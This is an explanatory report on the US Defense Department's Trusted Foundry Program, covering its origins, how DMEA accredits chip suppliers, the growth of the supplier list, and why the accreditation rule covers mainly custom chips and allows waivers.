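# The US Trusted Foundry Program and the accreditation of chip suppliers

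## What is the Trusted Foundry Program, and what was it set up to prevent?

The Trusted Foundry Program is the US Defense Department's arrangement for getting sensitive computer chips from makers it has vetted. It dates from 2004 and has two parts. One commercial foundry (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers to other firms' designs) guarantees government programs access to its production lines under contract. The Department also accredits company sites that design, make, package, test or broker chips for military use. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Defense Department body in Sacramento, California, manages both parts.

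DMEA's public page on the scheme, *Trusted Supplier Program*, defines trust narrowly, as confidence that comes from assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind the critical parts of national security systems. The assessment takes place before a chip exists and covers who will handle it and how. A trusted source is supposed to keep an unbroken chain of custody, face no reasonable threat to its supply, prevent tampering, and protect the chip from reverse engineering (working out its design by taking it apart).

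### How a custom chip is made, and who could tamper with it

To design a custom chip, or application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), engineers decide what the circuit must do, lay out its transistors and wiring, and produce a database that describes every layer of the chip. A mask maker uses that data to make masks, patterned plates that work rather like photographic negatives. The foundry shines light through the masks onto a silicon wafer, etches and deposits material, and repeats the cycle until the wafer carries many copies of the chip. The wafer is then cut into individual chips, which are packaged (sealed in cases with electrical contacts) and tested. For some chips, the buyer must also load data that determines what the circuit does, a step called configuration.

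Few chip companies still handle every stage of production themselves. *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by a Defense Science Board task force of outside experts advising the Secretary of Defense, described an industry in which firms were contracting out nearly every stage. They did so because production was expensive. A full-scale factory then cost close to $3 billion, and a set of masks for a 90-nanometre chip cost more than $1 million. The figure in nanometres labels a generation of manufacturing, or process node, and smaller numbers are newer. Each hand-over between firms also brings new people into contact with the chip.

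The task force considered the early stages the most dangerous. Designers and mask makers work directly on the design database, so a disloyal employee could copy the whole design or add extra circuitry, which engineers call a hardware Trojan. The task force judged the foundry a less attractive place to add hidden circuits, but foundry staff could substitute other chips or shift the process settings slightly so that parts fail long before they should.

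Packaging and testing come next, and by 2005 nearly all packaging and most testing took place abroad. The Defense Science Board also rated the delivery of finished chips a very high risk. As a historical example of late tampering, it described how Soviet agents in the early 1980s intercepted typewriters on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and altered them, which gave the agents a copy of every document that embassy staff typed on them. Tampering during delivery lets an attacker pick a single target, whereas tampering at the design stage affects every unit. The last opportunity for tampering is configuration, because the configurable chips of 2005 had only limited protection against changes to the data that buyers loaded into them.

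### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Three different things can go wrong with a chip supply, and the program's documents have a word for the absence of each.

Integrity means that the chip does what it should and nothing else. At a 2015 hearing, Representative Jackie Speier described a hypothetical US warship whose monitors go dark during a blockade because the Chinese army had planted a kill switch in its radar five years earlier (House Armed Services Committee, *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics*, 2015). She said such a switch might need as few as 1,000 transistors among hundreds of millions.

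Confidentiality means keeping the chip's design and purpose secret. For example, anyone who obtains the design of a cipher chip learns something about how the government protects its messages. Glum (2024), in *Trusted Access to Microelectronics*, adds that knowing what a part is for, or merely which type of part a weapon contains, could help an enemy defeat the weapon.

Availability means that the military can get a chip when it needs it. In September 1999 an earthquake shut every factory in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry. The factories restarted within weeks, but the Defense Science Board judged that serious damage would have set off a worldwide scramble for factory time, in which the Defense Department and its contractors would have had little leverage. Chips can also become unavailable because weapons stay in service for decades, much longer than most commercial chips stay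 in production, so the part that a radar needs may no longer be made.

### Custom chips, FPGAs and commercial parts

How exposed a chip is depends partly on whether it is custom or commercial. A custom chip is made for one customer and one use, so everyone who works on it has access to a design that matters to an enemy. A commercial part is sold on the open market, and its maker does not normally know which buyers will put it in a missile. The Defense Science Board accepted that this anonymity lowers the risk but added that commercial parts might still be compromised.

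The field-programmable gate array (FPGA) falls between the two. It leaves the factory in a standard form and the buyer configures its circuit afterwards, so the factory never needs to see what the military wants the chip to do. But FPGAs are intricate and hard to validate, and the task force warned that matching changes to the hardware and the configuration data could be impossible to detect. It noted that nobody had yet seriously tested military uses of FPGAs by attacking them.

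Custom chips are still used because they perform better. The task force reprinted figures from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin that compare custom chips with FPGAs for one space system. The custom version took 27 months and $30 million to develop, against 5 months and $1.5 million for the FPGA version. But it drew 2,600 watts instead of 4,200 and weighed 260 pounds instead of 412, which matters a great deal in orbit.

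The task force drafted a procurement clause in 2005 that covered digital custom chips and exempted commercial parts, FPGAs sold under standard part numbers, and purely analogue custom devices. For the systems it covers, the policy that DMEA now quotes likewise requires custom chips with a specific military use to come from accredited suppliers.

### The government's own factory

The government had earlier built its own factory to make classified chips. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995), the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, identified the need in fiscal year 1983. Commercial firms could make the chips but did not want to comply with the agency's security requirements and delivery schedules. The factory, called the Special Processing Laboratory, was built at Fort Meade, Maryland,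 from 1986 to 1990 and cost about $125 million, including equipment.

National Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker, supplied the manufacturing technology and ran the plant, but it is unclear for how long. According to the Inspector General, the NSA took over in January 1991, but *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*, a 1998 trade-press article by Rhea, describes the company as still operating the plant.

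In 1995 the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA was not using the plant fully and recommended that the agency consider making unclassified chips there too. Three years later, Rhea reported, the NSA's marketing director for microelectronics was promoting the plant at a defence conference for quick, small orders. It could turn a design into chips in 12 weeks, or in three weeks for a special order, and had already served the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

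The NSA estimated that equipping its plant to make the next generation of chips would cost $1.7 billion, according to *Defense Microelectronics* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. That was more than thirteen times what the plant had cost to build, and a factory that serves one government cannot spread such costs over many customers as a commercial foundry does. Despite the plant's new customers, the NSA planned to close it in 2006 and was contracting with IBM to make its classified chips instead.

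### The 2003 strategy and the IBM contract

On 10 October 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a Defense Trusted Integrated Circuits Strategy. The Defense Science Board's summary of his memo lists five goals: identifying facilities, identifying products, near-term solutions, research, and a healthy commercial chip industry. According to Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, the Pentagon's acquisition office and the NSA then used money from Congress to establish the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004. Mak (2015) gives the same year in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, GAO testimony to Congress.

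As a near-term solution, the NSA set up a Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) to manage a sole-source contract with IBM. Mak testified that IBM was the only US-based firm able to meet military and intelligence needs for trusted chips at the leading edge, which in early 2005 meant 90 nanometres. Glum describes two contracts, one for access to the factory and the other for security services, with the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department sharing the cost.

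The access contract was "take or pay". Each year the government paid a fixed sum in advance for a bundle of prototype runs, production runs and licensed blocks of ready-made circuitry. It could trade one kind for another within that sum, but it lost whatever it had not ordered by the end of the fiscal year. The government could renew the contract each year, for up to ten years in total. This made the government a predictable customer for IBM. It had been an awkward one because military orders are tiny by commercial standards. The Defense Science Board roughly estimated that the Defense Department's share of world chip demand had fallen from 7 percent in the 1970s to 1 or 2 percent by 2004.

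Sharing wafers also helped programs that needed only a few dozen chips afford to use a modern factory. A multi-project wafer carries chips from several programs, and the programs split the cost of masks and processing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed this method through a service it launched in 1981.

IBM staff whose work involved the product held clearances up to Secret. The more automated the plant, the fewer people needed clearances. The same accountability controls applied to unclassified trusted parts as to classified ones. The foundry had to give two years' notice before retiring a manufacturing process, so that programs could place a last order.

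So the access contract provided availability, and the security contract provided integrity and confidentiality. But the access contract only protected a small customer from being turned away by a busy factory, not from losing the factory.

### The 2005 warning

The Defense Science Board task force reported in February 2005, when the IBM contract was already in place, and called the program a good start and a temporary measure. It argued for vetting chip makers because "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication." It said that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably find a malicious change. A briefing from SEMATECH, the chip industry's research consortium, gave some of the reasons. The number of signal combinations to test becomes unmanageable, and imaging would have to resolve features nanometres across, through the package and the upper layers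 of the chip.

If nobody can check a chip, whether it can be trusted depends on who makes it, and the Defense Department had few suitable factories to choose from. The task force expected 59 factories worldwide to be using the newest wafers, which were 300 millimetres wide, by the end of 2005, but only 16 of them would be in the United States. Most of those 16 made memory or processors and could not switch to small custom orders. Only one could certainly make trusted chips for the department, and at most two others might be able to.

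The task force wanted every custom chip in a mission-critical system to come from a trusted foundry, with waivers only for compelling reasons. It also wanted more trusted foundries, and complained that the Department had "no overall vision" of its future chip needs. One member, Thomas Hartwick, dissented in part. He agreed that the military needed a trusted foundry, but saw no case for using defence money to support an industry that was already very profitable.

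The report bases its argument on opportunity, showing how many people could tamper with a chip and how hard it would be to catch them. It calls for the intelligence agencies to find out which adversaries have the means and the intent.

### Accrediting the other suppliers

The program aimed to protect the steps under the foundry's control, but according to the task force, the best opportunities for sabotage lay in the design and mask data. The program required that data to be sent over secure lines, which addressed only part of the problem.

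The Defense Department widened the program over the next two years. In 2006, according to Mak, DMEA and other organisations settled the criteria for accrediting suppliers, which included security clearances for sites and staff, and the Department began adding firms with older manufacturing technology. Glum dates formal accreditation and audits to around 2007 and says the aim was a full range of suppliers, from design to test. DMEA was well suited to older technology because, since its founding in 1997, it had specialised in chips that industry no longer made, buying production lines that commercial firms were abandoning and reverse-engineering obsolete parts.

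Officials began calling the enlarged scheme the "trusted supplier program", but "Trusted Foundry Program" remained the common name for all of it. For about a decade, two bodies ran it. TAPO, inside the NSA, held the foundry contracts, while DMEA accredited the other suppliers and managed the Defense Department's share of the funding. In 2016 the intelligence agencies handed over their part, and DMEA created a new TAPO within its own organisation.

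The foundry receives money each year whether or not the government uses all the capacity it has reserved. But an accredited supplier, as Blessing points out, receives no yearly contract and no guaranteed business, only a status it can use when bidding for government work. By August 2014 there were 63 accredited suppliers besides IBM, 15 of which could fabricate chips. Industry officials told GAO that customers had made minimal use of them, mainly because they lacked IBM's technology.

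## What does a supplier have to do to become accredited?

Accreditation applies to one site and covers only the services that DMEA has approved there. To earn it, a company must obtain security clearances for the site and its staff, satisfy the government about its ownership, document how it will control every design and chip, and pass an audit. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), the instruction that governs the scheme, leaves the detailed criteria to DMEA. A later instruction, the department's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), describes accredited suppliers as "sufficiently trustworthy" for work on national security systems, which allows for some remaining risk.

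### Choosing the services

An applicant first has to choose which services it wants accredited. DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), a certificate for a BAE Systems site in Manassas, Virginia, lists five services: design, aggregation, broker, packaging and assembly, and testing. It does not list fabrication, so a military program could not order trusted wafers from that site. BAE's chip factory in Nashua, New Hampshire, had its own accreditation.

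An accredited site can add services later. Mercury Systems (2017), a maker of defence electronics, announced that DMEA had approved its Phoenix site for design. The site was already approved for broker, packaging, assembly and test services. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia receives DoD ‘trusted foundry’ accreditation* describes a similar extension of the nuclear weapons laboratory's accreditation, from design to fabrication.

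DMEA accredits nine kinds of service, and most of them match a stage in making a chip.

| Service | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| Design | Turns the customer's requirements into a database that describes every layer of the chip |
| Mask data parsing | Converts that database into files that a mask-writing machine can use |
| Mask manufacturing | Makes the patterned plates |
| Aggregation | Combines several customers' designs on one wafer |
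| Foundry | Makes the chips on wafers |
| Post-processing | Works on finished wafers before packaging, for example by thinning them or adding solder contacts |
| Packaging and assembly | Seals the chips in cases and connects them to their outer contacts |
| Testing | Checks that the chips meet their specification |
| Broker | Arranges work with other suppliers on the customer's behalf |

Aggregators and brokers don't have to make anything themselves. An aggregator prepares multi-project wafers, so it holds design data from several programs at once. A broker handles orders and deliveries. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), a slide deck from a National Defense Industrial Association conference, shows two ways to buy a trusted chip. A contractor can hire an accredited supplier for each stage, or hire one accredited broker to arrange all the stages. In 2016 the University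 of Southern California's MOSIS service, which began in 1981 as DARPA's wafer-sharing scheme, was accredited as both an aggregator and a broker.

DMEA has also approved at least one service outside the usual nine. MC Press Online's *IBM Receives Trusted Supplier Accreditation from the Department of Defense* reports that IBM, which no longer runs the chip factories it once used for the program, was accredited for security services embedded at another US chip maker.

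### Clearing the site and its staff

DMEA audits an applicant's procedures, and a separate security agency inspects the building and its defences, according to I-Connect007's *Defense Speak Interpreted*, a trade-press column from about 2020 that reproduces DMEA's process chart. The security agency was the Defense Security Service until 2019, when it took on clearances for individuals and became the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).

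A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may handle classified information at a site. A personnel clearance is the equivalent decision about an individual. DCSA normally grants clearances to contractors that need classified information for a classified contract. A company seeking its first accreditation may have no such contract, so the 2024 instruction also lets DCSA grant clearances at DMEA's request for the purpose of accreditation.

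The sponsorship works through a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement between the company and DMEA, according to the Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to Congress. These agreements also let DMEA acquire suppliers' intellectual property and production processes, so an applicant may be giving the government the means to make its products without it. If a supplier later stops making a part, DMEA can have more made on demand, and the military doesn't have to buy a lifetime's supply in advance.

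Once a site has its clearance, DCSA gives it advice and reports on foreign spying and approves any computer systems that will hold classified data. For a chip designer, computer security matters at least as much as physical security, because the computers hold the design database.

A cleared chip company must still convince DMEA that it can control designs and materials as they move through its plant. According to I-Connect007, there were about 13,000 cleared contractor facilities around 2020, and only 78 had DMEA accreditation, though most cleared sites have nothing to do with making chips.

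### Who may own a supplier

Before clearing a site, the government reviews it for foreign ownership, control or influence. The review checks whether a foreign shareholder, lender or parent company could obtain secrets from the site or interfere with its work. A company with foreign owners cannot get a facility clearance until it accepts an arrangement that limits their power.

The chip scheme added a stricter rule. According to Glum, DMEA's accreditation model allowed only companies fully owned and operating in the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing countries, which are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Neither the 2024 instruction nor the 2025 one lists these countries, so the rule seems to belong to DMEA's own criteria. A few suppliers have operated outside the United States. In 2016 they included an IBM packaging plant in Bromont, Quebec, and a factory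 in Sydney that belonged to the chip company Silanna.

GlobalFoundries looks like an exception. Its majority owner is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, yet the company runs the program's central foundry. It gained this role because IBM wanted to leave chip manufacturing. In 2014 IBM agreed to transfer its factories to GlobalFoundries and paid it to take over the business, which was losing money. The deal needed approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies.

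According to Glum, that approval required the government's contracts with IBM to pass to an American company, GlobalFoundries US, through novation, in which a new party takes over an existing contract with everyone's consent. GlobalFoundries US also had to operate under a proxy board of directors of approved US citizens.

In a proxy arrangement, the foreign owner keeps its financial stake but gives up most of its control. The proxy holders vote the owner's shares and oversee the business. The owner cannot tell the managers how to run a secure production line or ask to see a customer's design. This arrangement allowed the government to treat GlobalFoundries US as an American-controlled company despite its foreign owner.

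That met only half of Glum's rule, which also required a supplier to operate in one of the five countries. GlobalFoundries met this condition because the factories it took over from IBM were in New York and Vermont. An American board would not have been enough to qualify a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. The government also had an unusually strong reason to find a solution, because IBM was leaving the business and the Defense Department had no other foundry under a similar contract.

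### Writing down how the chips will be protected

Besides clearances, the supplier needs a system for controlling its work. NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a later version of the conference slides, lists the system's main parts: quality management, configuration management, process controls, internal and external audits, and a chain-of-custody plan with its own procedures and records.

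Configuration management means tracking which version of something is approved. A mask maker, for example, has to know that it is working from the final design database and that nobody has changed the file since the customer approved it. Process controls similarly guard against changes on the factory floor, where a small shift in temperature or timing could shorten a chip's life.

These measures are meant to support DMEA's four promises about trusted sources. The first is an assured chain of custody for both classified and unclassified chips. The 2023 slides describe it as documentation of how a supplier acquires, transfers, handles and disposes of materials and components. The supplier also logs materials and people and keeps sensitive items in sight.

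The rules on disposal matter because a chip that fails its test usually carries the same circuit as one that passes, so a thief could learn the design from it. A supplier therefore has to account for its scrap as well as for the chips it ships.

DMEA's second promise is that there will be no reasonable threat of disruption to supply. The 2023 slides make the stronger claim that accredited suppliers offer the Defense Department and its contractors "guaranteed access" in any quantity, even after a part's commercial life has ended. This is doubtful because only GlobalFoundries has guaranteed orders. A packaging company with little military work could still close or change its business. The slides also come from a session meant to promote accredited suppliers, and the panel included people from companies with an interest in the scheme.

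Finally, a supplier must promise to prevent tampering with the chip, whether deliberate or accidental, and to protect it against unauthorised reverse engineering. DMEA's definition of reverse engineering includes any attempt to find out what the chip does or where it is vulnerable. The supplier has to guard against its own employees as well as outsiders, because an employee could learn a good deal from a test program without opening the chip.

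### The audit and the certificate

DMEA then checks whether the supplier follows its own procedures. PCB007 Magazine describes a similar inspection in a separate accreditation scheme for makers of printed circuit boards, the boards on which chips are mounted. The scheme's auditors visit the site and ask for objective evidence that the policies, systems and training exist and that staff use them. They discuss their findings with the company at the end of the visit and send a formal letter within 30 days. The scheme accredits individual sites because physical and computer security differ from one building to the next, and the same reasoning applies to chip factories.

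An accredited supplier receives a certificate that names the site, the approved services, the category and the renewal date. The category is nearly always described as "1A", which, according to Sandia, requires the strictest protection measures and covers both classified and unclassified chips.

The "1" seems to come from Mission Assurance Category 1, the top level in an older ranking of military computer systems, for those that most needed integrity and availability. The Defense Acquisition University's page *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011) traces the link to interim guidance from January 2004, which directed programs in that category to use only trusted foundries for their custom chips. BAE's 2018 certificate still equates Category 1A with Mission Assurance Category 1.

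Category 1B is narrower. In 2016 it allowed Jazz Semiconductor Trusted Foundry, a broker in Newport Beach, California, to supply chips from an affiliated factory, but only for unclassified work. So a buyer with a classified design needs to check a supplier's category as well as its list of services.

Suppliers in the same category can still differ. Glum places GlobalFoundries' trusted foundry at the highest level of trust, above all other accredited suppliers, although many of them also hold Category 1A.

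### Keeping the accreditation

BAE's certificate ran for two years, from 27 January 2018 to 27 January 2020. The 2024 instruction requires DMEA to review accreditations every year, not only at renewal, but it does not describe a procedure for withdrawing one.

A change of owner can also bring a new accreditation. The trade magazine Defense and Munitions reports that a chip factory in Minnesota first gained Category 1A status in 2010, and that DMEA accredited it again in 2017, when SkyWater Technology was founded to run it. The former IBM plant at East Fishkill, New York, was on DMEA's list under GlobalFoundries, which later transferred it to the American chipmaker onsemi. I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024) reports that onsemi received a Category 1A accreditation for the plant in October 2024. A sale may change the owners,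 managers and security arrangements even if the building and much of the equipment stay the same.

### What it costs

The supplier pays for nearly all of this. The Department of Defense told Congress in 2014 that companies fund their own security infrastructure and the research agreements that DMEA uses to sponsor clearances. They also pay for security managers, data collection and the staff who run their trusted supplier programs. The Department did not estimate the total cost for a typical company.

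The cost of accreditation presumably varies widely. A small design firm might need a secure office and computers for a few engineers, whereas a foundry has to control masks, wafers and scrap throughout a large factory. Either way, the company spends most of the money before it wins any trusted work. Companies that already hold clearances for other defence contracts have less to pay for, which gives them an advantage over purely commercial firms.

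Accreditation may also help a supplier sell other services. SkyWater's chief executive, Thomas Sonderman, argued that the company's security benefits commercial customers too. The claim is reasonable for customers who worry about design theft, but Sonderman made it while announcing a new accreditation, which he had an interest in promoting.

### Following one chip

A contractor that needs a few hundred copies of a custom chip to encrypt messages in a military radio could have the chip designed, made, packaged and tested entirely at accredited sites.

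Many accredited suppliers also run an ordinary commercial line, and the Department of Defense warned in 2014 that they might not provide trusted service by default. It advised programs to require a "trusted flow" in the contract. Without that requirement, the contractor might choose an accredited factory and still receive a chip made with ordinary commercial handling.

With the right contract, Mercury's engineers in Phoenix could design the circuit and send the approved database to an accredited mask maker such as Photronics, which had a site in Allen, Texas, on the 2017 list. The Defense Department's terms for foundry access, which appear in InstantMarkets' *Trusted Foundry Access III Manufacturing*, require the foundry to get its trusted masks from an accredited supplier and through a trusted flow. The masks can be classified up to Secret.

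GlobalFoundries could then make the wafers at its factory in Malta, New York. DMEA accredited that site in 2023, and Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023) reports that the approval includes the company's 12-nanometre technology. The staff at Malta would keep records of the masks and wafers as they moved through the factory.

The finished wafers might then go to SkyWater's packaging plant in Osceola County, Florida. Its accreditation is valuable because little advanced packaging takes place in the United States. SkyWater and the county have a five-year Defense Department contract worth up to $190 million to equip the plant, although that contract did not yet require accreditation. After packaging, an accredited test company would check the chips and send them to the contractor. At each hand-over, the sender and the recipient could compare what was shipped with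 what arrived.

The contractor might save money by sending the wafers to a packaging company without accreditation. That company cannot legally receive classified chips unless it has a suitable clearance. Unclassified chips are easy to ship there, but the contractor loses a good deal of protection.

The chain of custody stops when the wafers arrive at the packager and resumes only at the test company. In between, someone could replace some of the chips with altered copies, or keep a few good ones and report them as broken. The chips are also easier to study at this point than later, because they are not yet sealed in their cases. The test company would notice a chip that did not work, but it could easily miss a substitute that behaved normally under test. The Defense Science Board pointed out this weakness of electrical testing in 2005.

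The earlier precautions still have some value, because Mercury protected the design, Photronics protected the masks, and the wafers left Malta with a complete history. But the contractor can no longer be sure that the chips it receives are the ones GlobalFoundries made. A trusted flow has to cover every stage, so the accredited supplier at the last stage cannot restore the trusted status that the chips lost at an earlier one. For the most sensitive systems, the contractor's customer could buy packaging this way only if no trusted supplier were available and a senior official approved.

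### How many suppliers there are

The list of accredited suppliers grew quickly in the program's first decade and has changed little in size since. The Department of Defense counted 62 accredited facilities in July 2014, 17 of them foundries, and GAO counted slightly more the following month. By October 2016 the list had 78 suppliers.

The NDIA slides list 83 accredited suppliers in September 2023. These suppliers held 193 accreditations for individual services, an average of slightly more than two each. *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*, by Chen and Shen, also reports 83, while Glum gives 81 for 2024.

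The headline's "83 domestic firms" is misleading, because DMEA's total is a count of sites. The 2023 slides list 51 companies, three universities and four government organisations, 58 in all. Large defence contractors with several sites account for some of the difference. Lockheed Martin, for example, had four accredited design sites in 2017.

The number of foundries has not grown with the total. The slides show 16 in 2023, one fewer than in 2014, so the growth has come from other services such as design, packaging and testing. Some foundries work with silicon and others with materials such as gallium arsenide or indium phosphide. The NDIA slides from 2024 show manufacturing processes ranging from 3 micrometres, a technology several decades old, down to 12 nanometres.

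## Why does accreditation cover so few of the chips the military buys?

Most of the chips in American weapons come from suppliers that DMEA has not accredited. In 2023 the chief scientist of the Air Force, Victoria Coleman, convened 27 experts from government, defence contractors, the chip industry and universities to review how the Defense Department protects its chips. The panel found that the "vast majority" of the Department's chip purchases do not use the trusted supply chain, but gave no figure (Coleman, 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*).

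Much of the limited coverage is deliberate, because the Department requires accredited suppliers for only one class of chip. But programs have also won exemptions from the requirement, and there has been no accredited factory for the most advanced chips.

### The rule on custom chips

The Defense Department first told programs to use trusted foundries in January 2004, in interim guidance, but took almost nine years to issue a standing rule. In 2008 Congress ordered the department to write a strategy for managing the risks in its electronics supply. The strategy followed in December 2009, according to the department's 2014 report to Congress. The department issued Instruction 5200.44, the standing rule that put the strategy into effect, on 5 November 2012.

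One paragraph of the Department of Defense's 2012 text requires programs to buy chips, and related services such as design and packaging, from DMEA-accredited suppliers, but only if the chip is custom and will go into an "applicable system". A custom chip is one designed, made or tailored for a specific military use.

Applicable systems included national security systems, which US law defines broadly to include intelligence networks, cryptographic equipment and equipment that forms part of a weapon. They also included Mission Assurance Category 1 systems and any other information system that senior officials judged critical to a military or intelligence mission. Nearly every weapon therefore counts as an applicable system, and the rule is narrow mainly because of the word "custom".

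Blessing describes the 2012 instruction as requiring programs to use IBM's trusted foundry. The instruction's paragraph on accreditation names no company, though programs that needed leading-edge chips had no alternative to IBM at the time.

Later amendments changed little. The August 2016 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.44* (2012) added the words "using trusted processes", so an accredited supplier also had to run the job through its accredited process. In October 2018 the department kept that wording and moved responsibility for the instruction to its research and engineering office.

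The Department of Defense replaced the instruction on 16 February 2024. The new version drops the old mission categories and covers any system for which a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact. It also names some systems, including nuclear weapons, missile defence and protected satellite communications. The instruction now covers more systems, but it still requires accredited suppliers only for custom chips.

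### What the rule leaves out

Suppose a new radar contains 400 chips. Four are custom chips that clean up the incoming signal. The rest are FPGAs, processors, memory and power regulators that the contractor orders from catalogues. The radar is part of a weapon, so it is an applicable system, but the radar program can comply with the rule and still buy the other 396 chips, 99 percent of the total, from suppliers without accreditation.

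The rule still treats the other 396 chips as possible risks. Under the instruction, a program's engineers carry out a criticality analysis, in which they list the system's missions, work out which functions each mission depends on, and trace those functions to particular hardware and software. They then rate each part by what would happen if it failed, so a commercial memory chip can be as critical as a custom one.

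For critical commercial parts, the program relies on other precautions. It can test samples, look for counterfeits, design the system so that one bad part does less damage, or ask the Defense Intelligence Agency whether a supplier has worrying connections. The Department of Defense told Congress that the agency had completed more than 1,678 supplier assessments by July 2014. Such an assessment may reveal that a hostile government has a stake in a supplier, but it does not put security-cleared staff in the supplier's factory or create a record of custody there.

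The Department of Defense's 2012 instruction directed programs to manage supply risks for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) and circuit boards if the supplier could tell that they were for military use. It also called for a separate strategy for parts that manufacturers modify for the military, for example to withstand radiation. But it did not extend the accreditation requirement to standard FPGAs.

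The Department of Defense has little power to extend accreditation further. Coleman's panel compared the Department's influence at each stage of a chip's life. Its influence over the design of custom chips is high, because a military program sets the requirements and usually hires the contractor that designs the chip. It has limited influence over masks and wafers, and none over commercial parts, which are developed without military requirements in mind. A company that sells memory to phone makers has no reason to get security clearances for its engineers just to sell a few thousand chips to a radar contractor.

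The panel also found that programs develop custom chips only as a last resort, when no commercial part has the functions, performance or security they need, because custom chips are expensive to develop. In Lockheed Martin's comparison for a space system, the custom version cost 20 times as much to develop as the FPGA version. The accreditation rule may add to this reluctance, since a program that chooses an FPGA also avoids the search for accredited suppliers.

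The panel's headline finding is a poor measure of compliance, because most purchases that bypass accredited suppliers break no rule. A better measure would be the share of custom chips for applicable systems that come from accredited suppliers. The panel did not estimate that share and reported only that some of the Department's custom chips do not come from accredited suppliers.

### Low use and exemptions

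Industry officials told GAO that contractors made minimal use of suppliers other than IBM, and their account is the main public evidence on how much contractors use the scheme. Mak told Congress in 2015 that GAO's auditors had analysed data on how much contractors used accredited suppliers, then interviewed three of the contractors that used them most.

The industry described its use of accredited suppliers as "minimal," but GAO's public testimony gives no usage figures and its full report is restricted. The auditors had chosen contractors that were among the heaviest users, so other contractors probably used these suppliers even less. The finding predates the growth of DMEA's list of accredited suppliers.

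Until 2024, the paragraph that required accredited suppliers had no provision for exceptions. Programs asked for them anyway, and the Department sometimes refused. Coleman's panel studied one refusal, for a new generation of military GPS receivers. The receivers had to be small and use little power, and they needed a custom chip more advanced than any accredited supplier could make. The program and its contractors looked for a substitute and found none.

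The program asked for relief from Instruction 5200.44, and the Pentagon's acquisition office refused. The program then drew up its own protections for using a commercial foundry, which the same office approved as a pilot. Getting access to the technology took more than two years. GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre process gained accreditation in March 2023, more than three years after the program asked companies to bid.

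The 2024 instruction created a formal exception. When no trusted supplier is available, the head of the organisation buying the chip, such as the Secretary of the Army for the Army, may approve another source. The official must first consider the risks, including what intelligence agencies know about the supplier, how vulnerable the part is and what testing could reveal.

The exception depends on what "available" means, which the Department of Defense does not define. A program clearly qualifies if no accredited foundry can make the chip. It is less clear whether a program qualifies if an accredited foundry could make the chip, but only after a year's wait or at three times the price. A strict official would tell the program to wait or pay, while a more lenient one might decide that the foundry was not available in practice.

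Blessing argues that the Department has been lenient. He writes that it has often waived the requirement to use trusted suppliers for financial or scheduling reasons, and that many contractors have been able to get around its rules. He also notes that the Department has published no measurable thresholds for the use of trusted chips, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a waiver was justified.

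Blessing does not count the waivers or cite a source for them, so his account does not show how common they are. The GPS case shows that at least one program with a strong argument was refused. Both accounts could be true, since the way the rule was applied may have varied between offices and over time.

Blessing also criticises the newest instruction, from June 2025. In it, the Department of Defense tells its organisations to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available". For chips in general, they may use accredited suppliers, evidence about the chip itself, or another risk-based method that their own head approves. Blessing objects that the heads of these organisations can therefore still waive the requirements.

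Letting the buyer approve its own exceptions creates a conflict of interest. A service secretary answers for late and over-budget weapons, while the harm from a compromised chip might not appear for years, if ever. But the secretary's staff know the weapon and can weigh a small risk of tampering against the certain harm of sending forces into combat without it. An outside office might be stricter, but it would also find it easier to refuse exceptions because it would not have to deal with the delay.

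### Why chipmakers can do without the military

Waivers matter more because accredited suppliers cannot make the most advanced chips the military needs, mainly because of the cost of building and running factories. Mak testified in 2015 that a leading-edge factory cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more to run each year. Each new generation costs more than the last. Many companies merged, specialised or stopped making their own chips, and production moved mostly to Asia.

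A factory with costs this high needs customers who order in enormous quantities. At the 2005 price of $1 million for a set of masks, the masks alone cost at least $2,000 per chip for a military program that needs 500 chips, but about ten cents per chip for a phone maker that needs 10 million.

An order for 500 working chips uses very little of a large factory's capacity. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 600 chips of one square centimetre, so the order might need only one or two wafers, while the factory processes tens of thousands a month. Sharing wafers makes the masks affordable but does not make the military a more important customer.

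The military's share of world chip demand had fallen to 1 or 2 percent by 2004. A decade later, Mak testified that the Defense Department's requirements had little influence on the commercial market, and Blessing wrote in 2025 that its demand was still low compared with commercial demand. Big foundries hardly need the military's business, so they have little reason to accept the clearances, ownership reviews and special handling that accreditation requires.

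The long service life of weapons is another obstacle. An Army research centre estimated that 70 percent of the electronics the Department buys are obsolete before the weapon that uses them enters service, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon acquisition chief signs new policy for managing loss of manufacturing*.

The engineers who design a weapon may want the newest chips available, while the people who maintain it want the same chips 20 years later. Foundries rarely offer both. Many accredited foundries suit the maintainers because they run older processes with smaller commercial markets. A leading-edge factory suits the designers, but it has strong commercial reasons to replace its equipment long before the weapon is retired.

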